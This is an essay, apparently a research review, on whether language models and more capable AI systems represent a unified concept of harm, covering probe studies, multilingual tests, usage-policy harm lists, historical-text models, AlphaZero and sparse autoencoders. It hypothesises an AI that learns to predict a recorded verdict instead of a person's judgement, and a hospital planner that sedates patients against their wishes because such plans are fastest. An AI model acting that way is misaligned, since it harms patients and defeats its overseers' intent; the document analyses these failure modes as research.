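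The harmless prompts in the broad test came from XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful counterparts. These harmless prompts should have been hard negatives, yet the probes flagged at most 1.2 percent of them. Classifiers that only counted words or short strings of letters also scored about 0.98 on this test, but only 0.54 to 0.57 on the matched pairs. XSTest prompts are mostly short questions, while the harmful AdvBench prompts are commands, so a classifier can separate them by form. The XSTest prompts would be hard negatives only if they were compared with harmful prompts that looked similar.

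The models do seem to encode more than the topic. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the matched pairs scored at least 0.98 on the rest in the three models he tested, but a word-counting classifier trained the same way scored 0.955, so the wording still revealed a lot. More convincing evidence comes from a direction he fitted to about 3,000 varied requests, none from the matched pairs, using a method that discounts features that vary a lot for other reasons. This direction had an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.974 on the pairs and ranked every pair correctly. The usual simple direction therefore seems to miss much of what these models represent about harm.

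### The same prompts in other languages

If a model's concept of harm doesn't depend on English wording, a probe trained on English prompts should also work on Swahili ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. They made an easy set of prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and a hard set whose harmful and harmless prompts both came from XSTest. Their paper describes the harmful XSTest prompts as safe, apparently by mistake. Prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy set but only 0.53 on the hard set.

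Each set had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Balani and Panda trained a separate probe on the English version of each set, then used software to translate the prompts into nine other languages. The last column of the table rates translation quality from 0 to 100. They calculated it by translating the hard prompts back into English and comparing short strings of letters in the results with those in the originals.

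| Language | Easy set, Qwen | Hard set, Qwen | Hard set, Aya | Translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | – |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
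| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

With easy negatives, the Qwen probe worked almost perfectly in every language. With hard negatives, it still worked well in French and Spanish, but much less well in the three low-resource languages, for which developers have relatively little text. In Amharic it was barely better than guessing. The easy distinction was also clearest much earlier in the network. In Aya, the best layer was the third of 32 for the easy distinction and the twentieth for the hard one, which suggests that the easy probe relied on something simple.

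Bad translation doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have nearly the same translation score, but going from easy to hard negatives lowered the Qwen probe's score by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, those with less text still had larger drops after a statistical correction for translation quality.

Word splitting is harder to rule out. For each English word, Qwen needs about one token in Mandarin but more than eight in Telugu. Languages that Qwen and Aya split into more pieces tended to lose more. When Balani and Panda controlled for splitting as well as translation, the amount of text in a language no longer had a statistically significant effect, but splitting didn't have one either. Nine languages are too few to separate the two effects. Qwen splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic but lost only 0.07 on Hindi, which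 suggests that splitting isn't the whole explanation.

The translation score may also miss the errors that matter most here. A hard negative often depends on a double meaning, such as "kill" meaning to end a computer process. Software could translate "kill" as a verb that applies only to living things, then translate that verb back as "kill". The score would be perfect, but the Amharic prompt would no longer be clearly harmless. Prompts written by native speakers would avoid this.

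Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself gets worse in low-resource languages. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they never trained a probe in Amharic or Swahili. The models may represent the distinction in those languages along a different direction, which an English probe would miss. They may also just be poor at Amharic. A probe for an equally subtle distinction unrelated to harm would be a useful comparison. The high scores may also partly reflect recognition of individual prompts, because the French test prompts were translations of the prompts used to train the probe.

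*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. Across 23 languages, the three chat models tested refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. A harmfulness direction computed from ten widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on this direction, and the signal may have been too weak to trigger refusal. Adding more of the direction often restored refusal.

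Balani and Panda fairly object that the harmless prompts in this study were too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. But Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures, and that some cases may need better representations. Both groups could be right. A model might distinguish a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe in Swahili, and use this to decide whether to refuse, without being able to distinguish killing a computer process from killing a person.

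### Harm directions before safety training

A harmfulness direction in a chat model could also be a product of refusal training. Llorente-Saguer's April 2026 study offers a way to check. He fitted a direction to the base model in each of four model families, then applied it unchanged to the chat version. The table shows the angle between the base model's direction and the one fitted to the chat model, and how well the base model's direction worked on the chat model.

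| Family | Angle between directions | AUROC of the borrowed direction | AUROC of the chat model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 |

In three model families, the borrowed direction worked almost as well as the chat model's own. The exception was Gemma, where the borrowed direction caught only 17.5 percent of harmful prompts with false alarms limited to 1 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the chat model's own. Training had apparently changed which direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma, but the model still represented the difference.

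The base models had only learned to predict text, so refusal training can't have created the direction. The most likely source is the text itself. People write about bombs and poison in different contexts from banana bread, and a model has to learn those differences to predict what comes next. Llorente-Saguer also tested chat models that other people had modified to stop refusing. The directions from these models scored within 0.003 of those from the unmodified models.

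But his negatives probably weren't hard enough to show that this direction represents harm. He included the harmless XSTest prompts, but he compared them with harmful prompts from other collections, as Schwarz did in his broad test. They were slightly easier to distinguish from harmful prompts than the Alpaca prompts were. For AdvBench, for example, the average AUROC was 0.998 against XSTest and 0.992 against Alpaca. Schwarz's matched pairs are a better test of the same method, but all five of his models had already learned to follow instructions. Testing such pairs on base models would show whether models learn from ordinary text to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, or mainly learn which topics are dangerous.

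Even a base model isn't completely free of company influence, because recent ones are trained on web text that includes chatbot conversations, published usage policies and much discussion of both.

The direction also depends on how researchers read the network. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods on the same chat models, one combining the representations of all the tokens in a prompt and the other using only the last token's. The two directions were about 73° apart, although each separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the network, which may not be the feature the model uses.

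### Injuries and usage rules

Better negative examples wouldn't help if the list of harms were wrong. One widely used list comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which combined the uses prohibited by OpenAI and Meta into 11 categories. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) divided each category into five subcategories and, with the help of an AI model, wrote ten questions for each. Shah and colleagues used the resulting set of 550 questions, CatQA, to train their 55 probes, and Park and colleagues took their 11 categories from CatQA.

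The list includes physical harm, child abuse and malware, but also adult content, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. The subcategories include adult-themed humour, partisan commentary and retirement planning, and one of the 55 "harms" in Shah and colleagues' study is tax planning. OpenAI's rule covered financial advice without qualified review, while Meta's closest rule prohibited practising a profession without a licence. Only OpenAI prohibited political campaigning. A company can have good legal or commercial reasons for such rules without believing that retirement planning harms anyone. *Safe LoRA* (2024) lists the 11 categories under the heading "Usage Policies", which seems a more accurate name.

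Other lists have the same problem. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, includes requests for an investment plan, advice on dating apps and help with campaign materials. The safety classifier in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) has a category for "Unauthorized Advice", and users can replace the whole list with their own policy. This design is sensible for a product, but a model trained on such labels learns to apply a policy.

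If one direction covers both stabbings and tax planning, it may represent "things a chatbot shouldn't help with" rather than harm. However, the questions are often more harmful than their category labels suggest. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) prints examples from CatQA, including a question under "adult content" about how to drug someone with chloroform for sex without consent, and one under "tailored financial advice" about how to claim tax credits improperly. Park and colleagues' own prompts include both an advertisement that impersonates a candidate, which deceives voters, and a pornographic screenplay, which has no obvious victim.

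Their results fit this difference to some extent. After they subtracted general harm, adult content still had one of the strongest remaining signals, while political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. We would expect this if the political and financial prompts were mostly about deception and recklessness, and the models had learned to treat pornography separately. A more direct test would be to train a probe only on requests to injure, rob or deceive people, then apply it to harmless requests that break a company's rules. If a request for ordinary retirement advice scored as high as a request to poison someone, the probe would be detecting company policy.

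Companies affect their models' moral judgements. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' judgements of 116 short moral stories with those of a representative sample of Americans. Models from different companies gave systematically different weight to concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and each company's larger models were further from the American answers than its smaller ones. These differences could come from training data as well as deliberate policy.

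### The same dilemma in six languages

The language of a question also affects a model's moral judgement. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025, since extended to newer models), Farid, Lin and colleagues asked 13 models in six languages whether various actions were permissible. If models had simply absorbed the morality of each language's speakers, their judgements in Hindi should match those of Hindi speakers about as well as their judgements in English match those of English speakers.

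The models agreed with people's judgments more in some languages than in others. On dilemmas that people had judged in their own language, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These dilemmas needed no translation, so bad translation can't explain the gap. On a set of dilemmas with answers from Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better in Russian than in Chinese.

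The explanations differed less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had one AI model classify another's reasoning, and found that weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. They think models use much the same moral abstractions in every language but apply them differently. This is plausible, but a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict, and a human expert checked only 40 of the classifications.

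The study measured permissibility rather than harm. A model could recognize the same injury in Hindi and English but give different answers about whether it was justified, as people in different societies sometimes do. Its answers could also differ because it is worse at Hindi. Still, a model with a single, stable moral outlook should have been more consistent across languages. The results also give little support to the idea that switching languages makes a model apply another society's concept of harm.

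### Models trained on historical text

Almost every current model has learned from the modern web, directly or through another model's output. We could compare such a model with one that learned from different text to find out which of its concepts come from the world and which from recent culture. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model suitable for this comparison, with 13 billion parameters, that learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. That text describes many murders, accidents and betrayals, but it includes no chatbot transcripts or AI usage policies.

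The developers also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the download page for both models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The two models differ mainly in the content of their training text, but also in its quality. Scanning errors make old text harder to learn from, and talkie does somewhat worse than its twin on standard tests, even when the tests leave out questions about later events.

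The separation isn't perfect, because the developers' filters missed some later text, and talkie has a little information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. The developers trained the chat version on old etiquette books, but they also used Anthropic's Claude to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it. A study of harm should therefore use the base model. Talkie is also only a rough guide to any one period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, reports that talkie tends to sound more modern than typical nineteenth-century writing, probably because more of its training text comes from the later years.

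No published study seems to have measured how talkie represents harm. The closest is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether talking to talkie would change people's opinions of the past. In it, talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed sentences about 12 moral questions, including spanking, contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage, and took opposite sides on 10 of them.

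The researchers deliberately chose contested questions, some of them because American opinion had changed so much, and didn't ask about clear injuries, such as a broken arm. This makes the result weaker evidence that moral concepts depend on culture than it sounds. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in much more than its training text. It often declined to take a side, so the researchers had to force it to choose. Talkie answered that spanking was justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", and that racial differences would spoil the harmony of a marriage. These are partly claims about consequences, so some of the disagreement may be factual, like disagreement about which mushrooms are poisonous.

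A better test would use the base versions of talkie and its twin. Researchers would write matched pairs of short events in words familiar to readers in both 1930 and 2026, such as a nurse giving a patient medicine and a nurse giving him poison. They would train a probe on each model using half of the pairs and test it on the rest. A word-counting classifier trained on the same pairs would show how well wording alone distinguishes the harmful events from the harmless ones. Because separately trained networks don't share coordinates, the researchers would compare how the two probes rank the same new events, rather than compare the probes' directions.

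The new events should include three groups:

- Plain injuries and losses, such as a fall from a ladder or a burned house. If the models learned about harm from what happens to people, the two rankings should be similar here.
- Harms that few people knew about in 1930, such as lung cancer from smoking. The models should disagree at first, but much less once the description includes the medical facts.
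- Disputed cases, such as a spanking or an insult to a family's honour. The researchers could state the consequences in full, so that any remaining disagreement wouldn't just reflect different expectations about what happens next.

Agreement on the first group would be good evidence that the concept doesn't come from AI companies or the modern web. Like agreement between human societies, it would be weaker evidence about very different minds, especially since the writers of 1930 used much the same English words for right and wrong as people do now. Comparing more distant cultures would help a little. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several English models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one for classical Chinese. But the Polish models have at most 349 million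 parameters, so if they failed to distinguish medicine from poison, their small size would be as likely an explanation as the culture their training text came from.

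## Would a more capable system keep the concept of harm or split it?

Talkie and its modern twin are about equally capable, so comparing them can't show what happens to a concept as a system's understanding grows. Better understanding sometimes divides concepts. Physicists, for example, now distinguish heat from temperature, where people once used a single concept for both. A system with a much better world model than ours might likewise need to split "harm" into several concepts.

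### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a hospital puts a very capable AI system in charge of its beds, staff and drugs, and tells it not to harm patients. By then, one of three things could have happened to the concept:

- *The system keeps it.* Something compact inside the system corresponds to harm, and the system uses it to plan.
- *The system splits it.* The system plans with finer concepts, such as tissue damage, distress and broken agreements, which don't agree on all cases. It can still work out what people would call harm by combining them. This is fragmentation.
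- *The system has no simple equivalent.* Any recipe for harm in the system's own terms would be enormously long and full of exceptions.

On an ordinary hospital ward, a system that kept the concept of harm could look identical to one that split it, because overdoses and falls are bad by almost any measure. Conversation might not reveal the difference either, because even a system with no simple equivalent of the concept could answer questions about harm correctly by predicting what an English speaker would say.

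Systems that keep the concept of harm, split it, or have no simple equivalent should behave differently in unusual cases, or when researchers interfere with their internals. Suppressing one component would change a system's judgements about wounds, grief and theft together if it had kept the concept, but only some of them if it had split it. A system that had split the concept might also make plans that conflict with its answers. It might say that sedating a frightened man against his will would harm him, but sedate him anyway because its planning only took account of distress. In a system with no simple equivalent, corrections would generalize badly, so correcting hundreds of mistakes about drugs might do nothing to prevent a mistake about privacy.

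### How much would translate?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into a strong AI's ontology, but he gives Yudkowsky's contrary view a 10 to 20 percent chance. That view could hold even if a translation exists, provided it is very long. A translation that takes L bits to write down is one of about 2^L candidates of that length, so by the same counting argument as for "apple", developers need at least L labelled examples to single it out. That could be 30 examples for a short translation and a billion for a long one.

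In his reply, Yudkowsky predicted that some concepts would translate much better than others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, a system that never experiences effort might have no concept of "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. That would be fragmentation, although Yudkowsky added that "easy to understand" might be general enough to have an equivalent. He also guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether developers can reliably point a system at any goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed more on this, because he doesn't expect current training methods to reliably point a system at a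 goal either.

It is hard to say which concepts are reflective. Yudkowsky listed "marriage" among those that aren't, but another participant pointed out that people can disagree about a couple with both a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest might say they were never married, while their neighbours say they were. They all know the same facts but give different weight to church and law. People who agree about everything that happened to a patient can disagree in the same way about whether he was harmed.

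One participant argued that if a system needs human values to predict people, it also needs the values that people profess but don't act on. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. Another participant replied that neither people's professed values nor their choices form a coherent whole that extends to circumstances far from ordinary life. Both points seem right. A capable system would have good reason to track what people call harm, but in some new situations people may have no settled view to track.

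Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about, such as trees and bodies, are natural abstractions than he is about human values themselves, mainly because values differ so much between cultures. Harm falls somewhere between the two.

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that the trend might reverse. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones have confused concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. Concepts become clear and familiar as models approach human level, then increasingly alien as models surpass it. If he is right, the growing similarity between people's concepts and those of today's models is poor evidence about much stronger systems.

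Wentworth expects a more capable system's new concepts to be unfamiliar to people but mostly learnable, much as people who have never seen snow recognize it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see it. He makes an exception for systems with so much computing power that they can use concepts too large for a human brain.

### A system that models people as quantum fields

A system could predict people perfectly without sharing their concepts. An extreme hypothetical example is a system that describes everything in terms of quantum fields, the basic objects of modern particle physics, and has no concept of a person. Its developers train it to predict whether a philosopher, reading about an event, will say that anyone was harmed. It makes no mistakes, so they deploy it where she isn't there to check its predictions.

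Instead of the philosopher's opinions, the system may have learned to predict the sound waves in one corner of her office, or the state of the computer memory that holds her verdicts. Throughout training, these matched her opinions exactly. Once she goes home, the air in her office no longer carries her verdicts, so a system guided by it would choose actions regardless of whether they were harmful. Testing on examples held back from training wouldn't expose the problem, because the developers recorded those in the same office and on the same computer.

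One reply is that a simulation of quantum fields doesn't label the words in it, so to predict text at all, the system has to find the speaker in its simulation and work out what she would say. It would practise this on an enormous variety of texts, and could then compute the philosopher's concept of harm whenever it needed to. The counter-argument is that training only rewards the system for matching the recorded text, so it might have learned to find that text in its simulation instead of working out what the speaker would say.

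Another reply is that the example mixes up two problems. A system with ordinary human concepts could also learn to predict the record instead of the philosopher, and a system that models the world as quantum fields might learn to predict the philosopher. The failure comes from ambiguous training and doesn't require strange concepts. Strange concepts probably make it more likely, though, because "what the philosopher thinks" is a simple idea only for a system that already has people in its ontology.

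The example is also physically unrealistic. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so storing one byte about each would take more memory than all the world's computers have, and a full quantum description would take far more. Small errors in the description would also grow quickly, as they do for the molecules in Wentworth's gas. Any system we could build will need summaries, and bodies, pains and plans are good summaries for predicting what people do. A more realistic worry is that a system would find slightly better summaries than ours that group events slightly differently.

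### Do larger models become more like people?

Two recent studies measured whether language models become more human-like as they grow. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models rate 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, such as movement, space and emotion. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the researchers ordered them by outside estimates of their size. Larger models related the ten aspects to one another more as people do, and their ratings matched people's more closely on eight of the ten. Size made no significant difference for the other two, emotion and animacy (roughly, how far a word concerns living things).

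The researchers also recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. They used the word ratings to work out how the speaker's brain responded to each aspect of meaning, then used those responses to predict activity in the listeners' brains. Overall, the models' ratings worked about as well as the human ones. To compare them aspect by aspect, the researchers calculated

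overlap = R²(human ratings) / R²(human ratings and the model's rating),

where R² is the share of the variation in the listeners' brain activity that the prediction explains. For example, if the human ratings explain 4 percent, and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 5 percent, the overlap is 0.8. Overlap increased with model size for every aspect except emotion and causality, and it was lowest for emotion. In another comparison of the brain data, animacy was the aspect on which the models differed most from people.

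These results matter for harm because recognizing it often means working out who can be hurt and what they feel. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models only partly capture meanings that depend on emotional and social experience, and they list a word's relevance to social life as one of the weak points. However, overlap is low when a model's ratings help predict human brain activity that the human ratings don't explain, so the models might represent emotion differently from people or might have picked up something real that the average of 20 raters missed. The study also used ratings of isolated words, such as "father", and five models that are well behind current ones.

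A much larger study, *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared the behaviour of 50 models with that of people. The researchers gave the models the instructions and questions that people had received in 258 psychology experiments, which covered physical events, other people's thoughts and moral judgement, among many other topics. They scored each model by R², here the squared correlation between its average answers and people's. For comparison, they estimated how well two groups of people would match each other.

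| Type of experiment | Best model's match with people | People's match with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people's judgements better, and the correlation between size and fit was 0.81 for text. After controlling for size, newer models were significantly closer to people only on video. So models' judgements have become more human-like as the models have grown, but much more slowly than their maths and coding scores have improved.

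This is evidence against models already drifting away from human judgement, but only weak evidence about what happens beyond human level. Wu and colleagues considered whether models match people badly because the models are more accurate. Only 11 of the experiments had published accuracy scores. In these, people were right 79 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, which is not a significant difference. Gemini's answers tended to be more like people's in the experiments where it did better relative to them. The researchers therefore saw no sign that superhuman models are less human-like. But Gemini wasn't superhuman on these tasks overall, so this test was unlikely to find one.

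A good match in behaviour also can't show whether a system has kept a concept or split it. One model might judge blame with a single concept, while another combines separate estimates of intention, damage and foresight. If both combine the evidence as people do, they give the same answers.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

Chess gives a clearer view of what happens beyond human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether its network represented concepts that people use. They took some of these concepts from Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety, and defined another 116 themselves. The test positions came from human games.

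Probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They usually did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute these concepts. In a longer first version of the study, also called *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that one probe predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

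However, not every concept remained as easy to find. Stockfish's threat score is a weighted sum of various kinds of attack. During training, AlphaZero's representations matched this score more and more closely, then less closely as AlphaZero became stronger still. But probes could accurately detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, or was in danger of checkmate on the next move. This looks like fragmentation, because the human way of combining threats became harder to find even though particular threats were easy to find.

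Other explanations are possible. In the fully trained network, the scores for threats and for the balance of pieces were easiest to read in early layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero uses them as intermediate steps, then either discards them or encodes them in a more complicated way that simple probes would miss. They also point out that a low score for threats could mean that AlphaZero values the same threats differently from Stockfish.

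Some of the probes' largest errors suggest why the two programs might value positions differently. In 12 positions, the score predicted from AlphaZero's network was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave the possible capture out of its score because its search looks further ahead during exchanges of pieces. AlphaZero's network has to do some of that looking ahead itself. So two systems with the same board and the same goal can still summarize a position differently because they use the summary for different purposes.

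AlphaZero also seems to have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for them by comparing the moves it planned to play with worse ones it had considered. They searched for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's representations of positions in the better and worse sequences. They kept a direction only if they could teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and if AlphaZero's games captured it better than human games did.

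They then tried to teach these concepts to four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each grandmaster tried to find AlphaZero's move in some positions, studied its solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that all four improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. But each grandmaster saw only 12 or 16 positions in each phase, so the smallest gain was one more correct position. Some sets may have been easier than others, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles.

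The new concepts often combine familiar ideas, such as space and piece activity, in ways that go against human principles. In one line of play, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a lasting positional advantage. Schut and colleagues say these concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them. They suspect that people rely on rules of thumb about what matters in a given position, while AlphaZero learned its own way of judging this.

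The grandmasters could mostly follow AlphaZero's ideas, which fits Wentworth's expectation that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. But the researchers had selected for teachable concepts, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. Many of those were probably noise or applied to only one position, so we can't infer from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

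Harm resembles a threat in chess in that both matter because of what they lead to, and both come in several kinds. But harm is more likely to split than most chess concepts, because there is no agreed measure of how well a life has gone. The rules of chess define the pieces and what counts as winning, and AlphaZero receives the position of every piece as input, so it shares its goal and much of its ontology with human players before it learns anything. Two systems could predict a patient's future equally well and still have no common measure of which outcomes are worse.

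But AlphaZero never had to predict people. A system that works among people will constantly encounter the human concept of harm in laws, complaints and conversations, so it has a reason to keep at least the ability to compute that concept.

### When a tool splits a feature

Researchers often see concepts split when they take a network apart with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool rewrites each of the network's representations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list that it learns. Its training minimizes

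reconstruction error + λ × feature activity,

where a higher λ pushes it to use fewer features at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable. One, for example, responded to text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. When researchers trained a larger autoencoder, with a longer list, this feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. A feature for harm could presumably split into injury, fraud and humiliation in the same way.

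Such a split wouldn't show that the network itself had divided the concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Because the network was the same, any differences came from the autoencoders. The larger ones found some information that the smaller ones had missed and divided some broad features into finer ones, but they also merged features.

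The penalty on feature activity partly causes the merging. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of which are active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, it can have one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. If each active feature adds λ to the penalty, the penalty falls from 2λ to λ, although the longer list contains no new information. When Leask and colleagues applied a second autoencoder to the features of the first, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

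They conclude that autoencoders don't provide a unique and complete list of basic units, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. The number of harm features researchers find will therefore depend heavily on the autoencoder's size and the value of λ. A split does show that the network contains the distinction, because no tool could separate injury from fraud if the network represented them identically. But it doesn't show whether the network reasons with the broad concept or the finer ones. The remainders that Park and colleagues found after subtracting general harm are better evidence, because steering along some of them changed the models' judgements.

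To learn whether capability itself splits the concept of harm, researchers would have to use autoencoders of the same size on models of different capability. Comparing a small autoencoder with a large one on a single model can't show this, because the model's capability stays the same.

### When science splits a concept

Scientists have split many everyday concepts as their world models improved, and the old words often survived. In 1863, for example, the French chemist Alexis Damour distinguished two kinds of jade, jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers still sell both as jade, because both are tough, attractive stones that take a fine polish.

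The concept of memory split for a different reason. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror. Over several days he became much better at it, although he didn't recall having done it before. Psychologists now distinguish memory for facts and events from memory for skills. In healthy people the two usually occur together, because someone who has practised a skill tends to remember practising. But whether Molaison remembered the task depends on which kind of memory we mean.

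The philosophers Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers argue in *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism* (2017) that whether to eliminate a fragmented concept depends on the context and details of the debate, as well as on the term itself. So a brain scientist might need to avoid the word "memory" in one discussion, while a doctor asking about a patient's memory can keep using it.

Bradley's comparison of harm to phlogiston seems to go too far, because phlogiston never existed, while injuries, pains and broken promises do, even if nothing unites them. Harm is more like memory, which psychologists have divided into distinct kinds. A capable system might keep the word "harm" for talking to people and use finer concepts for its own planning.

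An old word that combines two concepts causes little trouble while the two go together, or when the difference doesn't matter for the task. A greengrocer can ignore the distinction between mass and weight because the two are almost exactly proportional everywhere on Earth. An astronaut in orbit weighs nothing on a bathroom scale, but her mass hasn't changed, so a doctor who tells her not to lose weight has to mean mass.

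A system that plans could run into such cases far more often than it would by chance. Suppose the hospital's system considers 1,000 plans and rejects any that would cause injury or distress. Of these plans, 900 are harmless by anyone's standards and 50 would injure or distress patients. The other 50 would do neither, but would override patients' wishes, for instance by sedating them before they could object. If the patients count that as harm too, they and the system agree about 95 percent of the plans. If the system chose at random from the 950 plans that passed its test, it would override someone's wishes about 5 percent of the time. But asking for consent takes time, so the plans that skip it may be the fastest. If all 50 are faster than the rest and the system picks the fastest plan that passes, it will override patients' wishes every time.

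If the system could still compute the human concept of harm, the hospital could have it reject any plan that people would call harmful. This would work for forced sedation, which most people already have a view about. It would work less well for a drug that painlessly removed a widow's grief along with her attachment to her husband, because people might disagree about whether it harmed her.
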